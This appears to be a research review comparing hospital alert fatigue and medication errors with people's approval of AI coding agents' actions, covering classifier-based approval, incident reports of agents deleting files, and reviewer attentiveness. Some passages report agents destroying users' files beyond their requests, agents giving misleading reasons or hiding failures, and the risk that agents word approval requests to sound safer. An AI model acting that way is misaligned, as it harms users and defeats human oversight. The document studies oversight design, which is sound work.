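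Asking a person about all 10,000 actions would be safer only if that person caught more than 8 of the 10. No group did that well in the planted-error experiments on approving agents' actions, though those experiments used different actions. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, and at that rate they would have caught one or two of the 10. Careful experts might do better than the classifier, and Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who already review every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

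The classifier's mistakes also differ from people's. One programmer may miss a command that another would question, but if the classifier mistakes a certain kind of instruction for consent, it can do so for every user who gives one. And because approval prompts are so rare, users have to trust that an action is safe when no prompt appears. They can lose that trust only if they discover damage from an action the classifier allowed.

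A user can't catch the actions the classifier missed by paying closer attention to the remaining requests, because those actions never produce a request. Someone has to check actions that the classifier allowed, for example by auditing a sample afterwards. An audit wouldn't undo a deletion, but it could reveal a recurring mistake before it affects more people.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Most evidence on automated approval is about whether the classifier blocks the right actions, but Anthropic has also compared harm in real use. From May to June 2026, its safety system flagged some Claude Code sessions for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A language model then scored how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. A harm score of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting records from a company's live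 database.

Harm at this level or worse that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This difference could have arisen even if the two modes were equally safe.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions only. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and in each mode 24 sessions involved serious unrequested harm. If the safety system flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent. Auto mode sessions might attract more minor flags because the agent works for longer, which would lower auto mode's rate. Longer sessions also give the agent more chances to do serious harm, which would raise it. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so it's unclear which effect was larger.

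Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode did not become the default until August. People working on live databases may have preferred manual approval because a mistake would be serious. But Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested, and if this preference were the whole explanation, the gap should shrink or disappear for minor harm.

The comparison may not measure human judgement very well either. In Manual mode, a user's broad permission rules still apply, so an agent allowed to run any Python command can do damage without asking. If Anthropic counted such sessions as manually approved, some of the harm came from actions that no person reviewed. The result would still be relevant to a company choosing between the two modes, but it wouldn't show that people had reviewed and approved the dangerous actions.

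An AI company could get a much clearer answer by switching a random half of its users to a new default a month before the rest, then comparing serious harm per session and per hour of work between the two groups. It would have to look for harm the same way in both groups, including in sessions its safety system hadn't flagged. Anthropic found that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests, but this is also hard to interpret without random assignment. Those customers may have been heavier users already, and more pull requests don't mean fewer mistakes.

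### Measures to keep reviewers attentive

Some decisions will still go to people. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into automation and human judgement to list many ways to help them stay attentive. They didn't test these proposals on people supervising agents, but earlier experiments suggest what to expect from some of them.

**Reviewing plans and batches.** A user can approve a plan before the agent starts, or review all the changes together after it finishes a block of work. Users reject 39 percent of plans, but nobody has shown that this prevents harm. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would then do. That assumption would be safer if the software blocked any action outside the approved plan. Showing related actions together may help, since people in an experiment by Hossain and colleagues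 approved fewer unsafe requests when they could see the user's instruction and the agent's earlier steps. Reviewing a finished batch is useful for edits that the user can undo, but it comes too late to stop a payment or an email.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks, changes of task and sharing long jobs among several people. These measures should help reviewers who start out attentive and then tire. They would have done little for Anthropic's testers, who missed most dangerous commands even at the start of a session. They may do more for trained reviewers who perform better at the start, such as the Houston pharmacists, whose errors rose sharply on busy shifts.

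The person who approves an agent's action could be someone who doesn't benefit from the work. Pharmacists already have this role in hospitals, and the comparison by Hussain and colleagues offers some support for involving them, although it measured whether prescribers took advice, not whether pharmacists caught more errors. An independent reviewer who wasn't there for the user's conversation with the agent could easily misjudge what the user had agreed to, which was the action classifier's most common mistake. Pharmacists mostly don't have this disadvantage. The reviewer would need to see the original request and be able to ask the user about it.

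To make reviewers think before approving, a system could have them record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what assumption their approval rests on. Recording a decision first might reduce anchoring, since the reviewer would have an independent opinion to compare with the agent's. Asking a question is similar to requiring a reason, which changed little in the Philadelphia painkiller trial. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Programmers who dislike such a system might turn off approval requests if they can do so with one click.

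**Planting errors routinely.** Planted errors have worked well in research, and Mitchell and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues both propose using them in everyday work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed a larger share of hidden defects after learning which of their earlier solutions had failed, which gives some reason for optimism. Reviewers also tend to miss problems that are rare, and planting errors should reduce this tendency by making problems more common. But the improvement might disappear when the planting stops, and reviewers might learn to recognise the planted errors without getting better at catching real ones.

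A company would also need many planted errors to judge one reviewer. If a reviewer catches 6 out of 10, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to more than 80 percent. Results pooled across a team would be much more precise. Pooling would also reduce Mitchell and colleagues' worry that employers will use this kind of monitoring to watch and rate individual workers.

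## Case reports: two medication errors and damage done by AI agents

Case reports are better than experiments for showing how one error gets past a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse in turn, because someone has asked the people involved what they saw and why they carried on. Experiments can measure how many errors reviewers miss, but case reports can't show how often this happens, because people rarely write up cases where a pharmacist phoned about an odd dose and the doctor corrected it. PSNet cites a *Boston Globe* investigation that attributed more than 200 deaths over five years to staff not heeding alarms from patient monitors, but notes that few studies have measured the harm from alert fatigue.

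### A 39-fold overdose in San Francisco

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease went into the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), for a routine colonoscopy. He usually took one tablet of Septra, a brand of the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, twice a day. That evening a nurse gave him 38½ tablets. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, interviewed the staff involved for his book *The Digital Doctor*.

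*Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015) explains that the error began when a pharmacist asked the doctor to re-enter the order so that the dose would be 160 mg, the amount in one tablet. She typed 160, but the software kept the unit from her earlier entry, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and multiplied the dose by the boy's weight. The order therefore came to about 38½ tablets, one for each kilogram he weighed.

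The software warned the doctor that this was an overdose, and she clicked past the warning. The pharmacist also got a warning and clicked past it. The hospital's doctors received 30,000 pop-ups a month and its pharmacists 160,000, according to Wachter in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* The software didn't distinguish serious errors from minor ones, according to Seegert's report on one of Wachter's talks in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015).

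Wachter presents the two clicks as alert fatigue, but they could have other explanations. PSNet reports that colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts". A doctor who follows that advice can stop reading alerts without months of exposure to them, because she has learned from others that they are seldom worth the time, which is usually true. The doctor and the pharmacist had also just agreed on 160, the number on the screen, and Seegert reports that they saw what they expected and missed the unit. Habit, advice and expectation would all produce the same clicks, and interviews after the event can't separate their effects.

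The order then went to a $7 million robot, which packed all the tablets. In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter says that a technician would once have poured the tablets from a jar and probably stopped halfway to ask the pharmacist what was going on. The technician's surprise had worked as a safety check that was easy to overlook when the hospital automated the job.

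The nurse was the last check. She was covering a shift on an unfamiliar floor. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), she thought the dose seemed like a lot and considered asking the head nurse, but the head nurse was busy and she didn't want to look foolish. She scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the system confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. His mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, so he swallowed them all.

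He later complained of anxiety, mild confusion and feeling "numb all over", according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He then had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care. UCSF fired no one, discussed the case publicly, and changed its software and procedures.

#### Checks that relied on each other

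The nurse knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had already approved the order, and she trusted the barcode to settle any remaining doubt. After the first tablet, the scanner prompted her for 38 more. The scanner only compares the medicine in the nurse's hand with the order, so when the order is wrong, it confirms the wrong dose.

Suppose a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse each miss 1 wrong order in 10. If their misses are unrelated, 1 wrong order in 1,000 gets past all three. If the pharmacist and the nurse accept whatever the doctor has confirmed, 1 in 10 gets through, and the two extra reviews catch nothing. The San Francisco checks were slightly more independent than that, because the nurse had doubts. But she resolved them by relying on the earlier approvals, when a phone call to the pharmacist might have exposed the error.

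### The wrong drug in Nashville

In December 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, was recovering from a brain bleed. Her doctors ordered a scan to look for the cause and, because she was claustrophobic, prescribed the sedative Versed. A nurse, RaDonda Vaught, went to get it from an automated dispensing cabinet, which stores drugs and lists the ones ordered for each patient.

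Vaught couldn't find Versed because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She then used the cabinet's override (University of Florida, 2022), which here means searching for a drug outside the patient's own list, not dismissing an alert. She typed "VE" and selected the first result, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. In radiology she looked for a barcode scanner, but the unit had none. She injected the drug and left Murphey to wait for the scan. By the time anyone discovered the error, Murphey was brain-dead.

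A barcode scanner like the one that reassured the San Francisco nurse could have caught this mistake, because vecuronium didn't match the order. Scanning can catch a drug that differs from the order but not an error in the order itself, so whether a check helps depends on where the error started.

Vaught also missed several warnings. KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* notes that Versed is a liquid and vecuronium is a powder. The caps on vials of such drugs carry the words "WARNING: Paralyzing Agent". Both Vaught and the San Francisco nurse noticed something odd and found an innocent explanation. Vaught assumed that the hospital had bought a substitute for Versed during a drug shortage, and the San Francisco nurse had thought of a research programme.

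#### How routine the overrides were

The fullest defence of Vaught is *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022), from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US organisation that collects reports of medication errors. The article notes that nurses at the hospital used the cabinet override every day. In the days before the error, they had used it to get almost two dozen medications for Murphey.

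The hospital's medication safety officer testified that the cabinets had technical problems in 2017 but that the hospital fixed them weeks before the error. The nurses may have kept using overrides out of habit after the repair. Overrides were so common that Vaught had little reason to see one as a sign of danger. This explains why she was searching the cabinet's wider stock, but not why she didn't read the label on the vial.

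#### Arguments over the conviction

The hospital fired Vaught in January 2018. The same month, it reached a settlement that barred the family from discussing the error publicly, according to a timeline from UTCLE, a legal education programme. An anonymous whistleblower alerted the authorities that October. In March 2022, a jury convicted Vaught of gross neglect of an impaired adult and negligent homicide, but acquitted her of reckless homicide. She was not sentenced to prison.

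Prosecutors argued that Vaught had ignored her training and a series of warnings. She told the state nursing board that she had become "complacent" and "distracted" and had not double-checked the drug. Wachter generally attributes errors to systems, but he thinks hospitals sometimes excuse too much. He gives the example of hospitals where staff clean their hands only half the time despite gel dispensers every three feet. Reading the label before injecting a drug is a similarly easy rule to follow.

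ISMP's main legal argument is that recklessness means consciously disregarding a serious risk, and that Vaught probably never saw one. The jury may have agreed, since it rejected the reckless homicide charge. But the argument doesn't apply to her conviction for negligent homicide, because a person can be guilty of that without noticing the risk, if failing to notice it fell far short of ordinary care.

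ISMP's better argument comes from reports it had received from other hospitals before Murphey's death. In some, staff had also typed "VE" for Versed and taken out vecuronium. Other staff had missed or misunderstood the warning on the cap. When different people make the same mistake with the same equipment, punishing one of them does little to protect the next patient. According to EBSCO, one cabinet manufacturer introduced an optional five-letter search in 2020, and another made five letters standard in 2022. Even a distracted nurse who typed "VERSE" would not be shown vecuronium.

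The conviction also depended on the outcome of the error. ISMP argues that the same mistake would not have led to charges if Murphey had lived. The cause of death was in some dispute, since a Vanderbilt neurologist testified that the brain injury alone could possibly have killed her. Vaught reported her error immediately, and prosecutors used her admissions against her. Just after the verdict, the American Nurses Association warned that this would discourage honest reporting, which is a plausible prediction. A licensing board can require retraining or stop an unsafe nurse from practising, so it is hard to see how the criminal conviction made patients safer.

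### Files that AI agents deleted

Nobody seems to have investigated an agent's mistake by interviewing each person involved, as Wachter did. The closest evidence is the 290 public reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had done damage. The researchers excluded cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

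They found that the AI model was a cause in 168 of the reports, the software around it in 218, and the user's review in 105, with many reports having more than one cause. Of the 105, 80 involved approval in advance and 31 involved an uninformative request, including 6 that involved both. Where the user had switched off the requests, nobody reviewed the action, so most of the 105 show people avoiding review rather than reviewing badly.

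In one report, the user saw each request but approved it without reading it. The user and Claude were programming together, and Claude repeatedly deleted configuration files with `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files and folders without asking for confirmation. Because the user approved every request unread, each approval was a nominal review. Clearer wording would have helped little, since the user wasn't reading, but a request that looked different from the harmless ones might have helped.

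In another report, a user clicked "allow always" while Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, was installing software. The agent then deleted the contents of the user's home folder, including documents and downloads. That click seems to have removed the user's chance to review the dangerous command.

The collection also includes a case in which an approval request prevented a deletion. A user asked GitHub Copilot to move a file, and it proposed deleting the whole folder. There may be many more cases like this, but people have little reason to post about them when no files are lost.

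This selection affects all of the study's percentages. In 40 percent of the reports with a known outcome, nobody could fully reverse the damage, while Anthropic's estimate for agents' actions through its API is 0.8 percent. Both figures could be right, because people report the worst results. The reports include 97 about Claude Code and 61 about Codex, but we can't tell which is safer without knowing how much people used each.

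### Causes that recur

**Too many requests.** This cause is clearest in San Francisco and in the agent reports. Users of one version of Codex complained of 20 to 30 approval prompts per task, and the file-damage researchers say users who turn prompts off may otherwise face hundreds in a session. The Nashville evidence is more about a workaround that everyone used than about the number of warnings. Fewer alerts might have helped the San Francisco pharmacist, but Vaught needed a cabinet that made the wrong drug harder to select.

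**Uninformative wording.** The San Francisco order showed the right number beside the wrong unit. Agents' commands can also be easy to misread. Willison (2025) quotes a command that deleted most of a Mac user's files: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are ordinary project folders, but `~/` is the user's entire home folder. Whether or not anyone had to approve the command, a person glancing at the start of it would see nothing wrong. Careful reading doesn't always help. One report describes a Codex request that showed only the first of several linked commands.

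The file-damage researchers built a system that shows which files a command changed and holds the changes until the user accepts them. In tests with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agent to fit its goal, so the user would still have had to notice the damage.

**Trust in other checks.** As with the barcode scanner, users of AI agents can trust a safeguard that checks less than they think. The coding tool Cursor has a setting called External-File Protection. According to a reply in *Critical incident*, a Cursor forum thread about an agent that deleted a user's Documents folder, the setting covers the agent's file-editing tools but not commands run in the terminal. Another user lost more than 350 GB with both this setting and a separate file-deletion protection switched on.

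**Blame for the last click.** The last person to act is easy to blame because the record shows exactly what they did but may not show how many needless warnings they had already seen. In an interview with AHRQ, the US agency behind PSNet, Wachter cites a study that attributed 6 percent of about 100,000 medication errors to technology. He thinks this figure is probably too low, because people may not attribute the harm to technology when a doctor ignores a vital alert after 57 others that day.

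The user of a personal coding agent usually bears the loss as well as the blame. An employee who approves an agent's deletion of a company database would be in a position more like Vaught's, because the log would show their approval and a manager would be looking for the cause. Whether that employee deserves blame should depend on what the request showed and whether they had the time, knowledge and authority to refuse it. The Codex user could not have made an informed decision because the screen hid the later commands. The user who approved `rm -rf` without reading it had that chance and bears some responsibility, but so does a company whose software relies on someone reading every request.

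## Where prescribing differs from supervising AI

Prescribers and users of AI agents can both click through a prompt without reading it, but they work under different conditions. A clinical finding applies to AI supervision only if the conditions behind it are similar. Researchers can learn little from logs about what people understood or felt responsible for, so some of this comparison has to rely on interviews.

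Two interview studies cover hospitals. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 15 clinicians at a Boston hospital and seven people who help choose, build or review its alerts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who oversee AI coding agents.

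None of these samples is representative. Khan and Schnipper emailed about 444 clinicians and got four replies, then found the other 11 participants through colleagues' suggestions. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, which sells a coding agent and also employed the researchers. The interviews show how people explain their clicks, but not how common each explanation is.

### Whether expertise protects

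Prescribers have trained for years in the decisions that drug alerts concern, while the user of an AI agent may never have learned to read a shell command. The evidence that expertise helps people handle interruptions is mixed. If it does help, many AI users would do worse than the results from doctors suggest.

In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) examined 18 months of alerts in a Seoul emergency department. Residents, who are still in training, overrode 64.2 percent of their alerts, compared with 55.9 percent for faculty. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the severity of the patient's condition, the drug and the type of alert. They conclude that even experienced doctors need help from the software.

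The gap between faculty and resident override rates could be due to exposure as easily as expertise. The 100 faculty members received 1,691 of the 102,887 alerts, about 17 each, while the average resident received about 260. Faculty may have overridden a smaller share because they hadn't yet tired of the alerts. A lower override rate also isn't necessarily better.

Other studies disagree on whether seniority affects how doctors respond to alerts. Wang and colleagues cite research by Baysari and colleagues in which senior doctors read 17 percent of their alerts and junior doctors read 78 percent. They also cite two studies in which seniority made no difference to overrides. In their own study of the catheter alert, doctors of every rank from intern to specialist dismissed it at similar speeds.

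These results are compatible if expertise affects the accuracy of quick responses more than their speed. The more senior doctors in Newton and colleagues' study said they were less fatigued than they had been as juniors, because they could respond correctly with less effort. One recalled often choosing "advice ignored" as a junior without really understanding why. A specialist who dismisses an alert in two seconds may have recognised a harmless combination, while an intern who does the same may be guessing. To test this, researchers would have to compare how many of the dangerous alerts each group caught, which none of these studies did.

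Expertise probably helps people recognise a problem once they look, but it doesn't reliably make them look. This fits the planted-error experiment with Python tasks, in which advanced programmers fixed far more of the hidden defects than beginners but still missed many. Clinical results therefore probably overstate what a non-expert would catch in an agent's requests, and they don't show that an expert would be paying attention.

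### Work the reviewer couldn't have done

Drug alerts mostly go to people qualified to prescribe, whereas people often use an AI agent because they can't do the work themselves. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about releasing a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier: "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another relied on the agent's use of an unfamiliar library because they had no practical way to judge it. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this trust by necessity.

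Someone who doesn't know a language can miss a mistake even in a line they have read carefully. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that experts rely too much on AI just outside their own field. For software, they cite the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues. The two papers share an author, so they are not independent evidence.

How much this matters depends on whether there is another way to check the work. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that programs can test software, whereas legal work needs a qualified practitioner to assess it. Someone who can't read code can at least run it and see whether it does roughly what they wanted, but a tenant with an AI-drafted lease may not discover a bad clause until a dispute.

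Junior doctors also face alerts they don't know how to answer. One told Newton and colleagues that nobody had explained the right response, so "you just choose something that makes sense." But new doctors could ask a senior colleague. A person working alone with an agent may only be able to ask the agent whose work they are checking.

### What people learn from outcomes

Prescribers learn something about how their patients fare from blood tests, nurses' reports and return visits, but much less about the results of individual overrides. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that US clinicians dismissed 57.6 million alerts in 2014, about 5.5 million of them inappropriately. By the same estimate, the inappropriate dismissals led to roughly 196,600 drug injuries, or one for every 293 alerts dismissed, appropriately or not. At this rate, a doctor who dismissed 1,000 alerts a year would have three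 or four injured patients, and might not hear about any of them. An injury can appear weeks later, when another doctor is treating the patient, and can look like part of the illness.

When doctors do learn of a mistake, the effect may not last. Some doctors in Newton and colleagues' study had stopped clicking automatically after an error caused by fatigue, or after a change of role. One said that after a long time without another problem, "your brain kind of becomes complacent again."

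Hospitals can be slow to learn too. Khan and Schnipper found that the Boston hospital's information systems administration counted an alert as successful if it fired as designed and gave accurate information. The definition did not include whether clinicians found the alert useful or whether patients did better. The information systems team met monthly to review alerts that clinicians almost never accepted, but the committees that had approved those alerts often resisted removing them. The hospital retired at most two of its thousands of alerts a month, so clinicians keep seeing alerts they have learned to ignore. At that pace, retiring 1,000 alerts would take more than 40 years.

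An agent's mistakes tend either to show up sooner than a prescriber's or to stay hidden. A user may notice a deleted file within minutes, and Reid and colleagues say that software errors generally surface quickly. But a leaked password or a subtle bug may go unnoticed for months. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on a system for adjusting how much freedom a coding agent has, includes a survey of 21 experienced users. Thirteen named subtle bugs that pass review, the most common worry, and 10 named security vulnerabilities. The survey doesn't show how often either happens.

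Quick feedback should make users better than prescribers at recognising the kinds of action that cause visible damage, but it could also make them overconfident about other kinds. Developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study often treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although several said this depended on how good the tests were.

### Who answers for the decision

Responsibility strongly affected how the Australian doctors treated alerts. One was grateful for alerts about the medicines patients take home, because a mistake could be disastrous and "it is on you legally." Doctors gave low priority to alerts that went to a whole team, since each could assume someone else would deal with them. They also clicked through alerts automatically when they had little say in what was ordered. One said, "someone's told you to chart that med, so you just do it."

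A junior doctor who enters a senior's order is passing on a plan they didn't make, as an agent's user does. This makes the junior a better comparison than prescribers in general, and suggests that people check less carefully when the plan isn't theirs. However, the junior can assume that the senior has examined the patient and will answer for the choice, whereas an agent can't be held responsible in that way.

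Users of coding agents vary in how far they treat the work as their own. In a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, one developer reported reading and approving "every single line" because coworkers relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo prototype. Doctors also seem to respond to the stakes. In Yoo and colleagues' data, the override rate fell from 68.6 percent for the least severely ill patients to 57.1 percent for the most severely ill, though the groups also needed different drugs.

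Fear of blame could make people defer to AI. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that an expert who wrongly overrules an AI system may have to defend that decision, so agreeing can seem safer. Prescribers take a similar risk when they override an alert, yet they do it most of the time. Local custom may explain why. Junior doctors told Newton and colleagues that they learned how to treat alerts by watching colleagues dismiss them, and a doctor who does the same doesn't stand out. People supervising AI agents usually approve what the agents propose, so custom and fear of blame both favour approval.

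### Checks that come later

In many hospitals, a careless order still has to get past a pharmacist and a nurse. Both can fail, as they did in San Francisco, and pharmacists make more errors on busy shifts. But they have their own training and can question the order. Some of the Boston clinicians deliberately relied on the pharmacist's review, sending the pharmacy a note to explain an override. The alert still appeared because the software took no account of the note.

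A prescriber who can count on a competent pharmacist has some reason to spend less time on each alert. Programmers can have similar protection for code, which may go through tests and a colleague's review before anyone uses it. They have much less protection for commands. A command that deletes a folder runs as soon as the user approves it, yet the approval request may look almost the same as one for a harmless edit that two other people will examine.

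The later check is increasingly another AI system. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents and analysed Reddit discussions. They found that developers put much of their effort into planning, turned repeated corrections into reusable written instructions for the agent, and handed some of the supervision to other agents.

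One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the result more if they agreed. That may catch a random slip, but an error in the prompt could mislead both agents. A pharmacist can check the patient's record or phone the ward, so their agreement with the doctor is better evidence that the order is right.

People who review AI output may also check for different things than prescribers do. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, describes a shift from inspecting finished code to judging whether its design suits the project and will be easy to maintain. That is a sensible use of an expert's time if automated checks catch the detailed mistakes, but a reviewer who concentrates on the design could easily overlook one line that exposes customers' data.

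### Knowledge that goes out of date

The danger of combining two well-studied drugs rarely changes, even though suppliers update their interaction databases (monthly, for the Seoul hospital). Warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, for example, are as dangerous together this year as they were last year. A doctor who learns to recognise that danger can use the knowledge for a whole career, and the main risk is that a particular patient is an exception.

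What a user learns about an AI model may hold only until its next update. Reid and colleagues call these models' abilities "jagged", meaning that the models perform very well on some tasks and much worse on others. Small changes in the wording of a request can also change the response. An agent's good record on one kind of task is therefore limited evidence of how it will perform on a similar task, and weaker evidence of how the next version will perform.

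Justified trust is harder to maintain with an agent than with a familiar drug alert, because agents change quickly. In interviews held in July and August 2025, one developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after 30 minutes to an hour on a task, an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, so a user who still expects this may be wasting time on needless checks. It is more dangerous to trust an agent based on an earlier version's record, because the user may miss new kinds of error.

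### Volume and speed

A drug alert takes little time to read. Khan and Schnipper cite a study of a large health system where clinicians spent about 71 hours a month on 53,106 interruptive alerts, or just under five seconds per alert. One of the Australian doctors said the alert most likely to get read was about ten words long. The doctors complained about alerts that were irrelevant or repeated, or that arrived several at once, on top of pagers, messages and phone calls. They seldom blamed the number of alerts alone.

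An agent's user may have to read much more for each decision than a prescriber does. Reviewing a 200-line script takes longer than the five seconds that may be enough for a familiar drug pair. One developer who wanted to make a small change, such as a different font size, spent a long time working out the code because the agent had written it. When an agent corrects a mistake, a careful reviewer has to read the whole change again in case the agent changed something else too.

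Drug alerts can't arrive faster than clinicians enter orders, and the Seoul emergency department had only about 14 alerts per 100 orders. But AI agents produce material faster than people can review it, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. Overload could therefore be a more serious problem for people supervising agents than for prescribers.

Patient care is often urgent, whereas most agent work can wait, so software companies have more freedom to choose when to interrupt people. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 users preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two more wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Clinicians in Boston similarly wanted less urgent alerts to arrive in batches, or a way to minimise an alert and return to it later. An alert that appears while they are admitting a patient competes with the admission for their attention.

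### What can be undone

A doctor can cancel an order until the patient takes the drug. After that, a blood test or an antidote may still limit the harm. For many drug pairs, these chances to intervene make it reasonable to override the alert and monitor the patient later, provided someone does the monitoring.

The same plan works even better for most of an agent's edits, because version control can reverse them, but it fails for the few actions that take effect immediately and can't be undone. Carelessly approving an agent's action is therefore usually less harmful than carelessly overriding a medication alert, but in the worst cases it leaves less time to prevent the damage.

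Developers can reduce the danger by running an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can't reach real files or customers. One of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues did this to learn how an agent behaved. A hospital can't test a prescription on a copy of the patient, but it can test an alert. The Boston hospital ran new alerts in "silent mode" for up to about a month, recording when each would have fired without showing it to anyone. An AI company could test a new rule for approval requests the same way and count how many interruptions it would add.

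### Requests that the agent words itself

People write the text of a drug alert in advance, and the software shows the same warning to every doctor whose order matches the rule. An AI agent, however, can write the description that a person reads before approving its action. That description may leave out an important effect or make the action sound safer than it is, whether or not the agent's training produced anything like an aim to deceive.

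Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that didn't reflect what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. They also cite evidence that people take fluent writing as a sign of accuracy. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent was wrong about its own reasons roughly 10 percent of the time, and that its confident tone didn't reveal this. Another developer checked whether the agent's work matched its stated reasoning. This check can catch mistakes in carrying out a plan, but work that correctly follows faulty reasoning will still pass.

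Studies of alert overrides can't show how much an AI's arguments for its own actions sway reviewers, because drug-interaction rules don't produce such arguments. The experiments in which doctors received wrong AI advice are more relevant, although researchers wrote or chose that advice and the doctors weren't deciding whether to let an AI act. Override studies probably underestimate how often people will approve a bad action that comes with a convincing explanation.

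The risk could also grow over time because, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, poor oversight may feed back into training. If a developer trained a model on users' approvals, careless approvals could reward descriptions that sound good over accurate ones. By contrast, doctors' overrides don't change a drug alert's wording unless someone at the hospital or the supplier rewrites it. Claude Code's requests show the exact command as well as a description, but that protects only users who can understand the command.

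### Skill lost through reliance

A drug alert leaves the doctor to choose the treatment, so there is little reason to expect alerts to erode prescribing skill. A coding agent writes the code itself, and a developer who seldom writes code may become worse at judging it. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the less practice its human operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when something goes wrong.

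Developers can remain excellent programmers and still lose track of a particular project, which is almost unavoidable when someone else writes the code. They could then miss an agent's mistake because they no longer know how two parts of the program fit together. In the *Hedwig* survey, 12 of 21 users worried about understanding their own codebase less well.

The best-known clinical evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. As *Augmentation or erosion* reports, they compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. The researchers had expected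 experience to offer some protection, according to The Hospitalist.

#### Criticism of the Polish study

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that workload could explain the fall. Total colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

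The centres randomly assigned later colonoscopies to be done with or without AI, according to The Hospitalist, so doctors probably didn't reserve the AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas. The objection about workload still stands, because the comparison is still between an earlier period and a later one.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published letter, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and may put more effort into others, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. The letter says this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and recommends regular practice with it switched off. Reallocation may be a good description of what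 happened, but it doesn't help a patient whose doctor misses an adenoma during an unassisted procedure. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish researchers say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

#### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

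| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

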